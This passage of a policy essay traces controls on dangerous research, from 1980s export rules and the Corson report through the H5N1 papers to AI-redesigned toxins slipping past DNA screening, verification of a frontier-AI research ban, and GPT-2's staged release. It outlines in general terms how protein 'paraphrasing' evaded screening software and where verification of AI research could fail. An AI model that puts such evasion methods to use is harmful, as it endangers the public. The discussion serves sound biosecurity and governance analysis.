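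The Act punishes only people who intend harm or have reason to expect it, and a developer may not know what its model can work out. But Zhang and Henderson note that Warren inferred from the danger of the information itself that the magazine had reason to expect harm. They add that AI companies have publicly warned that their models might pose nuclear risks, and that a prosecutor could use those warnings against them. This gives companies a reason not to look for such risks, since a company that looked for them and reported them could be in a worse legal position than one that never looked. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a process for testing models, especially for smaller developers that have no private contacts with officials.

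To show how near the threshold might be, Zhang and Henderson cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information in 1976. The government classified his work. The example is weak evidence because, according to Bernstein, Bethe dismissed the design as worthless. Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach and suggest that governments might concentrate on later steps towards a weapon.

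The most far-reaching proposal concerns an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 ways governments might check that others are obeying a ban on certain research. Inspectors could interview researchers, reward whistleblowers or use software to examine a laboratory's code. Under another method, pre-publication review, organizations doing work close to the banned kind would submit their results to an international authority. The authority might use automated classifiers to speed up the checking. Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents.

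Breit's committee restricted only who could read a paper, and the research continued. Scher's reviewers would look for signs of prohibited research.

The greatest practical obstacle is a secret data centre, whose owners would have no reason to submit anything. Even a small one could be useful. Scher reports an earlier finding that developers had produced around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models with less computing power than eight advanced AI chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, however, so developers would still need larger experiments, which are easier to detect. Scher also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He does not specify which research the agreement would ban, a line that Congress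 found hard to draw in 1946.

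## American attempts to restrict unclassified science, and the Corson report of 1982

The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information, and by 1980 American officials were also worried about lasers and microchips. The government could classify research it paid for, but most universities refused secret work or did it only off campus. Officials therefore turned to export controls, which they had previously applied mainly to hardware.

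The Commerce Department administered one set of export rules, and the State Department administered another for arms. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), both required a licence to pass technical data to a foreign national, in writing or in conversation, unless an exemption applied. A conference talk could therefore count as an export if a Soviet scientist was in the audience.

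### Conferences and visitors

Ackland and Atlas (1982) reported in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* that the Carter administration barred scientists from the Soviet Union and its allies from two computer conferences in California in early 1980, a few weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That autumn the Commerce Department warned Cornell University that it would have to guarantee that nobody told an engineer due to visit from Eastern Europe anything that was not already public. According to Physics Today, the university withdrew the invitation because it thought the restriction would be hard to enforce and unfair to the visitor.

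The restrictions grew under the Reagan administration. In spring 1982 the State Department tried to limit what a Soviet robotics expert, Nikolay Umnov, could see at Stanford. When the university protested, the department seemed to back down, but then refused him a visa. Major universities also stayed out of a $225 million Pentagon programme on fast microchips because it restricted publication and the employment of foreigners.

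Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared Soviet intelligence to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" that sucked up formulas, patents and blueprints. According to the introduction to the National Academies report, officials were alarmed because they believed that America's lead in military technology was shrinking and that the Soviets could not have caught up without Western help. Weapons also relied increasingly on electronics that companies developed for civilian customers, so the government no longer controlled all the research that mattered.

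### The San Diego meeting

In August 1982 the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers held a symposium in San Diego. The night before it opened, the Commerce Department warned the organizers by telegram that some talks might break the export rules. In the morning, Defense Department representatives called individual speakers to a hotel room and asked whether the department had sponsored their work and whether they had clearance for their papers. Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* quotes an engineer who said that nobody asked him to withdraw his talks, but that the penalties scared him into doing so. Breaking the arms rules could mean two years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

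*Physics Today* counted more than 150 withdrawn papers out of 626. The physicist Dale Corson, in *What price security?*, gave the number as nearly 150. Early press reports gave lower figures. Ackland and Atlas wrote of more than 90 out of some 500, and *Science News* of about 100. The later counts are probably more reliable, which would mean that the meeting lost about a quarter of its papers.

All the papers were unclassified, although the Defense Department had paid for the research. Its spokesman said many authors had submitted their papers for clearance only two or three weeks before the meeting. Four Russians were attending, and Stephen Bryen, a senior Pentagon official, said the withdrawals had averted "a significant security disaster".

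The department could name a military use for at least one paper. According to *Science News*, it described small deformable mirrors that engineers could use to build a large mirror for sending a laser beam to a submerged submarine via satellite. The danger is harder to see in the two papers that Hajime Sakai, who worked on atmospheric physics at the University of Massachusetts, had to drop. He said that they contained only his own experimental results and material already in the open literature. An unnamed defence official told the magazine that the department was concerned about applications three or five years away, "maybe longer", which for papers like Sakai's is close to general caution.

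Corson expected many of the withdrawn papers to receive clearance later and appear in the published proceedings, where the Soviet scientists could read the talks they had missed.

The controls could also be inconsistent. In February 1983 an Army scientist was due to speak at a conference in New Orleans about using optical fibres in missiles, but withdrew after the Army called the subject sensitive. The other speakers also withdrew, and the organizers cancelled the session. Throughout the conference, Hughes Aircraft displayed its own fibre-optic missile guidance system in the exhibition hall, and the Army did not complain.

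### What the Corson panel was asked and shown

By then the National Academies had published the report of a panel that Corson led. The Academies had asked the panel to examine how the government controlled scientific communication and to suggest how to balance security against openness. Corson was a former president of Cornell, and five other members were current or former university presidents. But the panel of 19 also included four executives from high-technology companies, a former under secretary of defense, and a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes.

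All the panel's members obtained clearance to see secret material, and the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency briefed them. Six of them held the highest clearance. They met intelligence officials twice more, in May and June 1982, to find out what damage open scientific communication had already done. The panel therefore based its unanimous conclusions on the government's own evidence.

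The panel agreed with the officials that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology, including hundreds of pieces of equipment for making microchips, and that much of it harmed American security. But in their memorandum, which the National Academies published in an unclassified version, the six members with the highest clearance reported that universities and open communication appeared to be "a very small part of this problem". None of the documented cases of serious loss involved open scientific communication.

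Admiral Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, supplied the main figures. He said Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70 per cent of the militarily significant technology the Soviet Union had acquired. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and from publications that other Soviet organizations collected. Scientists and students accounted for only "a small percentage".

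These figures do not show how much came from the open literature. The small percentage refers to direct contact between people, while publications are counted together with purchases. The intelligence services also collected published material, so some of their 70 per cent may have come from journals.

The National Academies report acknowledges other gaps in the evidence. The government did not set up a committee to study the problem until late 1981, and the intelligence agencies had concentrated on other channels. To prove that a paper had done harm, an analyst would have had to trace its contents from an American laboratory to a particular Soviet weapon. The panel wrote that its failure to find such harm was "open to varying interpretations". Its evidence is good enough to show that open science was not the main leak, but it does not rule out some harm.

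The panel found that some Soviet-bloc visitors had abused their status by studying subjects outside their agreed fields, evading travel limits and, in one or two cases, taking part in illegal intelligence work. Some intelligence officers also regarded long hours in the library as suspicious, but the six members remarked that most American researchers would look suspect by that standard.

The panel worried less about papers than about know-how, the practical skill a visitor acquires by working in a laboratory for months. It was especially concerned about manufacturing "recipes", without which the underlying science may have little practical use. The wartime graphite work fits this view. Heisenberg had a good estimate of carbon's absorption in 1939, but German industry never supplied pure enough graphite.

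### The four conditions

Secrecy also harmed the country that imposed it. Scientists who could not read one another's work would find errors more slowly, and the best students might avoid a restricted field. As its main example, the panel credited the free spread of information about transistors in the early 1950s with giving the United States its great lead in electronics. The panel recommended "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead of the Soviet Union by inventing faster, and accepted that some findings would reach the Soviets.

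The panel did not want to leave everything open. It recommended restricting university research only if the technology met all of these conditions, set out in the National Academies report:

1. It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
2. It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
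3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly country that could also be a source has equally secure controls.

The panel gave two examples of research that should stay unrestricted. Work on monoclonal antibodies, identical antibodies made from a single line of cells, was moving fast but had no apparent military value. Aerodynamic design was useful to an air force, but the science behind it was changing too slowly to give the Soviets a near-term advantage.

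The panel wanted the government to consider classifying government-supported research that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. It saw a small grey area between open and classified research, mainly in microelectronics, where all four conditions held but classification was unwarranted. A contract for research in this area could bar citizens of certain countries from working on the project. It could also require the author to send a manuscript to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not order them. The panel wanted these terms in the contract so that researchers would know about them beforehand, and it advised against using the export rules for such work.

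### Applying the conditions

The carbon measurement of April 1940 meets most of these conditions, with Germany in place of the Soviet Union. Physicists had discovered fission only 16 months earlier, and Fermi's reactor first ran 32 months later. Nobody at Columbia knew of another measurement as good. Britain and France, the friendly countries most likely to make such a measurement, were already keeping their fission work secret. A German reactor could have been a serious military advantage, although Szilard could only guess how soon Germany might build one.

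The case for restriction is weakest on military application. A reviewer who applied the conditions strictly, without knowing about plutonium, might have treated a reactor as a source of power and allowed Fermi to publish. About a month later, Turner's draft supplied the missing step between a reactor and a weapon. The same conditions can therefore lead to different decisions within weeks, and a reviewer cannot take back a paper once it is released.

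In 1939, the number of neutrons per fission would not have met the condition about other sources, because Joliot's laboratory was also measuring it and would not withhold the result.

An ordinary materials paper might report how the size of the crystal grains in a common aluminium alloy affects the way it cracks under repeated strain. Companies that build military aircraft might find this useful. But the field changes slowly, the paper describes no production method, and Soviet designers would gain little from it in the near term. Laboratories in Sweden or Switzerland, which did not belong to the Western system of export controls, could easily make the same measurements. The paper should therefore be free of restrictions.

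The answer might change if the paper gave the furnace temperatures and cooling rates for a new turbine blade that only one American laboratory could make. Those details would tell readers how to make the blade, and the authors could leave them out and still publish the science.

The four conditions are demanding, and general unease about a paper would not meet them. A reviewer has to identify a specific path to misuse. She must name the military use and show that the adversary could exploit it soon and that secrecy would keep the information from them.

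### High walls around narrow areas

Corson summed up the panel's advice as building "high walls around narrow areas". He meant that the government should define a few sensitive technologies clearly and guard those well.

The Pentagon's Militarily Critical Technologies List did almost the opposite. The Pentagon had compiled it by breaking military systems down into their components, which Corson thought had been done very well. But nearly everything goes into a military system, and the list ran to 700 pages. It included high-vacuum technology and methods for making magnets that companies used every day. The second version was classified as a whole, so a scientist could face a heavy fine for breaking rules based on a list she was not allowed to read.

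Corson also explained why restrictions tend to spread. An official at the Pentagon's research agency might support a project without wanting any limits on it, but an officer elsewhere would write the contract and add restrictions to stay out of trouble. Corson could suggest only clearer policy from the top and better training for contract officers. He did not have much hope of seeing a short, clear list soon.

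### Inman's case for review

Inman gave the best-known argument for closer control in a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in January 1982. He said that the scientist's wish to publish freely and the government's need to protect some information were two powerful forces, and that a workable balance between them would be difficult to find. James Coates, in a newspaper article filed with the one by Ackland and Atlas, wrote that Inman called the loss of secrets a "hemorrhaging" and urged the censorship of papers by university scientists.

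Inman had already helped set up a milder system in cryptography. Around 1978 a researcher at the University of Wisconsin's Milwaukee campus tried to patent a cryptographic invention. After a long wait he received a postcard telling him that his work was secret and that he must not discuss it. The American Council on Education then brought mathematicians and officials together, and Inman helped them agree on a voluntary procedure. Researchers would send their papers to the NSA and to a publisher at the same time, and the agency could suggest changes.

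By early 1983 researchers had submitted about 50 papers, and Corson thought the NSA had proposed changes to only a couple. Both sides told the panel they were satisfied, although some researchers had declined to take part. The procedure resembled Breit's committee of 1940, except that the reviewers belonged to the agency with secrets to protect. Corson's panel doubted it would work in most other fields. Cryptography was so narrow that everyone in it knew everyone else, but optics and microelectronics had far too many researchers for that.

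The officials' best argument was that the risk would grow, because university research was moving closer to manufacturing and the intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to turn to universities as other channels closed. The panel accepted that its conclusions might need to change. But it replied that the other channels were still far from closed, and that basic research would bring the Soviets only long-term benefits, which they could get from other countries anyway. This reply works well for basic research but less well for production methods, which is why the panel kept a grey area.

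### The directive of 1985

The government took three more years to settle on a policy. In early 1983 an interagency group wrote seven drafts without reaching full agreement, then disbanded. At the time, about 10 departments and agencies were running 44 activities to study or carry out export controls.

On 21 September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The National Research Council's *Science and Security in a Post 9/11 World* (2007) credits the Corson report with contributing to the directive. The directive's text, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes industrial development and any research whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial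 or security reasons.

The directive applies to federally funded fundamental research. The results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" (White House, 1985), and if national security requires control, the government has to classify the work. This is simpler than the Corson report's approach because it replaces the negotiated grey area with a choice between classified and open. An official who is uneasy about a paper but cannot justify classifying it is supposed to allow its publication.

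Physics Today welcomed the directive as "a milestone", but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading revealed a loophole. A university that agrees to keep its results private also loses the directive's protection, because its work no longer meets the definition of fundamental research.

A president's directive also cannot override Congress. COGR, an association of research institutions, noted in a 2001 handout that nobody had revoked the directive, but also that Congress had removed all satellites, including those for research, and the related technical data from the Commerce Department's control. So Congress could tighten the rules for a whole field while the directive stayed in force.

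### Where the directive stands now

In March 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) described NSDD-189 as still current. The firm warned that the government might narrow the exemption for fundamental research when a project or collaborator posed a higher security risk, particularly as relations with China changed.

The newer restrictions, which officials call research security, mostly concern the people and institutions involved. ISDP's *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (2026) traces them to NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021 that responded largely to fears of Chinese interference in American research. The Biden administration expanded the memorandum's implementation. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* explains that the policies generally apply to federally funded research whose results scientists would normally publish,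 so they cover much the same work as NSDD-189.

According to the university association AAU, Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2025 to bar Pentagon funding to universities that do fundamental research with institutions on an official list. The act for 2026 extends the limits on such collaborations. Universities can still publish their results, but may lose Pentagon funding because of whom they worked with.

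Part of this approach resembles the Corson panel's, which allowed contracts to bar certain foreign nationals from sensitive projects, but only for technologies that met all four of its conditions. A rule based on a list of institutions, by contrast, can apply to an ordinary materials paper as easily as to a dangerous one. Such a rule may still be reasonable if the main concern is know-how, which passes between people who work together.

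Some critics think the present system relies too much on openness. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal to match security measures to the risk of specific research activities and to identify national security information more clearly, so that laws such as the Espionage Act can protect it. Although the proposal criticizes the status quo, it resembles the Corson report's idea of high walls around narrow areas. In August 2026 the White House released a new science and technology strategy. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) reports that the strategy calls for "novel security solutions" to keep the country's global edge.

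## Two biology papers with a foreseeable misuse: bird flu in 2011 and protein design in 2025

NSDD-189 gave American officials a choice between classifying federally funded research and letting scientists publish it. In December 2011 a government advisory board proposed an option in between, asking two groups of virologists to publish their work on bird flu without certain details, which only selected scientists would see. The board withdrew the request within four months. A 2025 paper on AI-designed proteins also left out details, which other researchers could apply to see.

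### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does. It does not spread easily between people, and before 2011 scientists were unsure whether it could evolve to spread among mammals. Two groups then reported separately that altered versions of the virus could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a substitute for people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*.

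Each paper contained a warning that health officials needed, that H5N1 might be able to cause a pandemic, and instructions that could help another laboratory make a virus that could spread in one. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel that advises the American government, thought the journals could print the warning without the instructions. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) proposed leaving out only the details that someone could directly misuse. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explained that selected scientists would still receive the full information.

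The board could separate the idea from the data more cleanly than Szilard could have with the carbon measurement. But both groups had used well-known techniques, so just knowing that the experiment had worked was useful to anyone thinking of repeating it.

CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) gives two reasons for the request, bioterrorism and the accidental release of the viruses. Butler and Ledford's *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (2012) reports that the board also feared publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses. Checking who received the details would have helped much less with accidents than with terrorism, because honest virologists can also have accidents.

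### "Reasonably anticipated" and "directly misapplied"

The board called research "dual use" if its results could serve both good and bad ends, which is true of a great deal of biology. "Dual use research of concern" was a much smaller category. It covered research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to produce knowledge, products or technologies that could be "directly misapplied" to threaten public health, crops, animals, the environment or equipment.

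The first phrase limits the category to harms that a competent reviewer can foresee from what scientists already know. The second excludes results that become dangerous only after much more research. A general study of how flu viruses enter cells might one day help somebody make a more dangerous virus, but a reviewer could not say how, and anyone who tried would still have to do most of the research. The definition therefore covers research only if a reviewer can describe a fairly specific way to misuse it.

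Unlike the Corson panel's conditions, the definition applies whether or not a hostile reader could get the same result elsewhere. It identifies papers for closer examination, and a paper that meets it may still deserve publication. Under a separate test, NSABB supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant risk in the near term, or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them.

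The government issued its first policy on such research on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the two papers. It applied to federally funded life sciences research. The 2024 version explains the word "directly" more fully, as meaning that someone could misapply the results "with no, or only minor, modification". *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, quotes this wording.

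On 5 May 2025, shortly before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research. It told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy, which made the policy's wording provisional. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) describes the order as calling for broader oversight, with an emphasis on checking orders for synthetic DNA. RAND was still using the 2024 definition in October 2025.

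### Why redaction failed

Nobody had a system for giving the missing details to the people who needed them, such as public health officials, who wanted to know which changes in the virus to look for. Fouchier's group listed suitable recipients and counted more than 100 organizations and perhaps 1,000 experts. In an interview quoted in *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, Fouchier said he would be perfectly happy with restricted sharing if it could work, but he expected a secret to get out once more than ten people had it.

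Fouchier was defending his own paper, but the board agreed that a system was missing. In March 2012 it called for a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them, and noted that this raised many legal questions. One of these may have involved NSDD-189. A paper restricted for security reasons might have lost the directive's protection, and sending the details to a foreign health ministry might then have required an export licence.

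The results had also begun to circulate. Fouchier had described his work at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board made its request. Editors, reviewers and board members had the manuscripts, and at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, experts discussed further unpublished data. Two laboratories had reached similar results at about the same time, as the Paris and New York groups had in 1939, so a third could probably do so too.

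The experts also disagreed about how dangerous the papers were. According to the commentary *The NSABB Recommendations*, the board heard from specialists in influenza and public health before making its first recommendation, and still judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits. Fouchier said he had not met a single public health specialist who opposed publication, and that only the biosecurity experts wanted to hold back. After its February meeting, the WHO advised publishing both papers in full.

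Fouchier argued that terrorists could not repeat his work in a garage and had much easier ways to do harm. This is a good reason to doubt that a small group could use the paper, but it does not apply to a government with its own laboratories. Small groups also read journals. According to the RAND paper, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax programme around 2001 after reading Western biomedical publications. The programme never produced the weapon he wanted, which suggests that the literature encouraged him but did not give him all he needed to succeed.

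### The votes of March 2012

Both authors revised their papers after the WHO meeting. The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March, questioned the authors and considered new information, some of it classified. It then voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had made some scientific clarifications. The board still wanted him to leave out any additional information that would help someone make a virus that could both cause severe disease and spread through the air between mammals.

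The majority thought nobody could misuse the revised papers in the near term because they did not describe such a virus. The minority thought Fouchier's paper did. They read it as showing that his altered viruses spread through the air and appeared to be as pathogenic as the natural strain. Both sides had read the same manuscript but disagreed about a step in the misuse path, whether the virus that spread was also deadly.

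They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the results to help health workers judge which natural strains were dangerous and decide which vaccines to stockpile. They also feared that other countries would stop cooperating on flu if the United States seemed to be holding back useful information. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so watching for the laboratory changes could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread.

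The minority's last point is strong, because a warning helps only if somebody can act on it in time. But the majority also listed uses that did not depend on detecting an outbreak as it happened, such as choosing vaccine strains.

It is unclear how much the lack of a sharing system influenced the vote. All the members agreed the country needed one, but the majority also believed the papers were less dangerous than the board had first thought, and might have voted for publication even if a system had existed. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said the board had come to better understand the public-health value of the work.

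The board could only advise. NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* lists a statement of 20 April that the health secretary agreed with the board's recommendations. The RAND paper cites later criticism that the government has rarely consulted the board on difficult experiments, and that the board stopped giving such advice after 2012.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government held that European export controls on dual-use technology applied to Fouchier's manuscript, so he also needed a licence to send the revised version to *Science*, an American journal. He thought the exemption for basic scientific research covered his work, but he applied under protest in April 2012 and received the licence within days. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

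Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch district court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such a paper needs a licence. American officials had reasoned similarly in San Diego in 1982, when they treated a talk to foreign listeners as an export. The requirement delayed the paper only slightly, but it let the Dutch government block publication even after the American board had recommended it.

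In March 2012 the board also complained that it had received the papers too late. By the time a manuscript is ready, the dangerous result exists, the authors expect credit for it and colleagues have often heard about it. The board wanted scientists and funders to identify such problems early in a project. RAND's working paper proposes that researchers assess the possible hazards before a project starts, soon after it begins and again when it ends. They would score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales, and an independent group could review their assessments. Early review would make it easier to plan what to publish, though it would not help with unexpected results.

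### AI-redesigned proteins and DNA screening

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for an October workshop on AI and biosecurity. He asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that companies selling synthetic DNA would not recognize it.

The question mattered because researchers who want to test a new protein usually order the DNA that encodes it. Companies that make the DNA, such as Twist Bioscience, check the customer and use software to compare the order with known dangerous sequences. An AI tool can propose a protein with a different sequence but roughly the same shape as a dangerous one, which Horvitz's team called "paraphrasing" the protein. Because shape largely determines what a protein does, the new version may still be dangerous, and the software may miss it.

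In the first test, two large DNA companies ran their screening software on thousands of redesigned versions of the toxin ricin. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that up to 100 per cent escaped detection. The Tech (2025) says the team sent the sequences to four companies, but Horvitz named two, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, in a Microsoft Research podcast. The number four may come from the larger follow-up study, which tested four screening programs.

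For that study, the team generated about 76,000 redesigned versions of 72 harmful proteins. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the programs flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. Developers then improved the programs, which still missed about 3 per cent of the redesigned ones. The team did all this on computers and made none of the proteins.

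### The companies learn first

Horvitz and his colleagues borrowed their procedure from computer security. A researcher who finds an unknown flaw in a program, called a zero-day, often tells its maker privately and waits for a fix before publishing.

The team approached the DNA companies and showed its first paper to a few trusted contacts, some in government. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, advised the team not to distribute the paper. The team worked confidentially for ten months with companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz writes that they delayed public disclosure until the improvements were in place and widely adopted. A preprint appeared in December 2024, and *Science* published the full study on 2 October 2025.

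The few people who could repair the screening were easy to find. The industry's association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has more than 40 member companies and organizations in 10 countries, and its chairman, James Diggans of Twist, joined the project. His colleagues could update their screening software while the public knew nothing about the flaw. Fouchier, by contrast, had counted about 1,000 experts who needed his details, and they could not have repaired anything with a software update.

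Sharing a flaw privately does not always lead to a repair. *Lessons from Suppressing Research* describes an attack on the internet's address system that Bellovin had discovered about 20 years earlier and shown only to trusted colleagues and an emergency response team. Attackers eventually used it anyway, and he concluded that his silence had mainly delayed the countermeasures. In Microsoft's case, the companies worked on the repair with the team that had found the flaw, so the delay was useful.

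### Who may see the withheld material

The team still thought publishing everything would be dangerous, since its data showed where screening failed. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted to limit the risk.

The compromise was managed access, in which *Science* printed the paper and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) controls the hazardous material. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes IBBIS as a non-profit launched in 2024 that also provides free DNA-screening software. As Horvitz describes the arrangement in Microsoft's account, a researcher who wants the material tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she intends to do with it. A committee of biosecurity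 experts then decides whether she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. If it approves, she signs an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on.

IBBIS divides the data and code into several tiers by hazard. The lowest tier contains low-risk summaries, higher tiers contain sensitive technical data, and the most restricted material includes the critical software. Researchers who only need to understand the results can therefore use the less hazardous material, and the committee can reserve its strictest checks for the software.

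The plan also deals with some of the problems that Szilard and Tate faced in 1946, when neither knew who could release a withheld paper. It provides for declassification when the risks subside and for another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS cannot continue. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the work permanently. Breit's 1940 committee also let a limited group see withheld papers, but it relied on a few physicists who soon had other war work.

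Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) describes an earlier AI study in which a drug-design program took less than six hours to propose 40,000 molecules that might act like nerve agents. The researchers published a warning but kept the chemical structures secret. Complete withholding is simpler than tiered access and less likely to leak, but other scientists cannot check the withheld results or use them to build defences.

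IBBIS is not fully independent of the paper. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, is a co-author, and its endowment came from the team whose data it guards. This may make little difference when the committee judges whether an applicant is dangerous, but it could matter if the applicant wants the data in order to criticize the study. The system also favours people with a recognized employer, since the committee considers affiliation.

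### Criticisms of the study

Nobody knows whether the redesigned proteins would work, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, called laboratory tests an important reality check, but said that treaties against biological weapons might rule them out. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University took the risk seriously but pointed out that turning a sequence into enough of a working toxin requires expertise, equipment, time and money. Some of the designs might be impossible to make in useful quantities. Someone could therefore get an order past the screening and still fail to produce a usable toxin.

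It is also unclear how many people would try this. Diggans said Twist had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and the number of people trying to misuse synthetic DNA might be close to zero. His company sells the DNA and he helped write the paper, so he has reasons both to reassure customers and to defend screening. His count also leaves out anyone the software missed, the problem the study was investigating. Still, his count is some evidence that attempts are rare.

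Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center criticized the defence itself in Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025). He notes that the programs failed more often as the redesigned sequences moved further from natural ones, and argues that the improvements do not solve the problem in general. He also sees the decision to restrict the software as a sign of weakness, because a defence that depends on keeping its details secret may not work for long. Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, called the test "weak", according to Fudzilla.

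Valencia is probably right that the repair is temporary. The design tools were already public, so a capable group could repeat much of the study without applying to IBBIS, and the tools will improve. Managed access still has some value because it keeps the team's data and software from people who could not easily produce them. An attacker without them would need time and skill to repeat the work, and would then face the difficulty of making the protein.

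Casadevall approved of the attempt to fix known weaknesses but asked what other weaknesses remained undiscovered. David Relman of Stanford University also praised the work, but said he wondered what anyone was supposed to do about a problem that kept accelerating.

### Extending managed access

Other researchers want to use managed access more widely. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes applying it to the AI tools themselves, with tiers based on risk. Bloomfield and colleagues, writing in *Science* in February 2026, proposed sorting biological data into levels with different access rules.

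*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises both plans but suggests that the second would probably have restricted much of the early research on the COVID-19 virus. In the first weeks of an epidemic, thousands of scientists may need the same data immediately, many of them in places the reviewers have never heard of. IBBIS can examine applications for one paper individually, but a system for a whole field would need to approve most applicants in advance or have a quick way to lift its restrictions in an emergency.

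## AI capabilities research: from GPT-2 to the laboratories' present rules

On 14 February 2019, the San Francisco company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it, sometimes coherently for a page or more. OpenAI described the system in a technical paper but withheld the full model because it feared misuse. Seven years later, Carter and Butchello proposed a similar arrangement, managed access, for AI tools in biology.

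### What OpenAI withheld

According to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the weights that training adjusts. It usually needed a few attempts to produce a good passage, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, about a twelfth of the full size. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It said such a model could be misused to write misleading news articles, impersonate people online, and automate the production of abusive or fake social media posts, spam and phishing messages.

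OpenAI described the model and these harms, but said little about who would cause them, or what GPT-2 would let those people do that they could not already do by hiring writers. Someone running a disinformation campaign also needs accounts that the platforms will not close and readers who believe the posts. If one of these was the main obstacle, cheaper text would have helped very little. By contrast, in 1940 Szilard could say which number mattered, what a reader would build with it, and which country had physicists able to build it.

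OpenAI called its decision an experiment and was not sure it was the right one. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss the consequences. It also noted that the techniques behind GPT-2 were central to AI research, so nobody could control them without slowing the whole field. This may be why it published the method and withheld the model.

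The digital-rights group EFF thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. It warned that hinting at dangers without backing them up was risky.

### Staged release and the copies

OpenAI published the rest of GPT-2 in stages to see how people used each version before it released a larger one. A model with 355 million parameters came out in May 2019, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

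In the meantime, four research organizations studied the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), summarizes the legal agreement that OpenAI drew up for such partners. A partner could not pass the model on, and had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could forbid publication only on safety grounds, but it decided for itself what counted as a safety ground. The Corson panel had proposed a longer review of 60 days for sensitive university research, but would have let the government only ask for changes.

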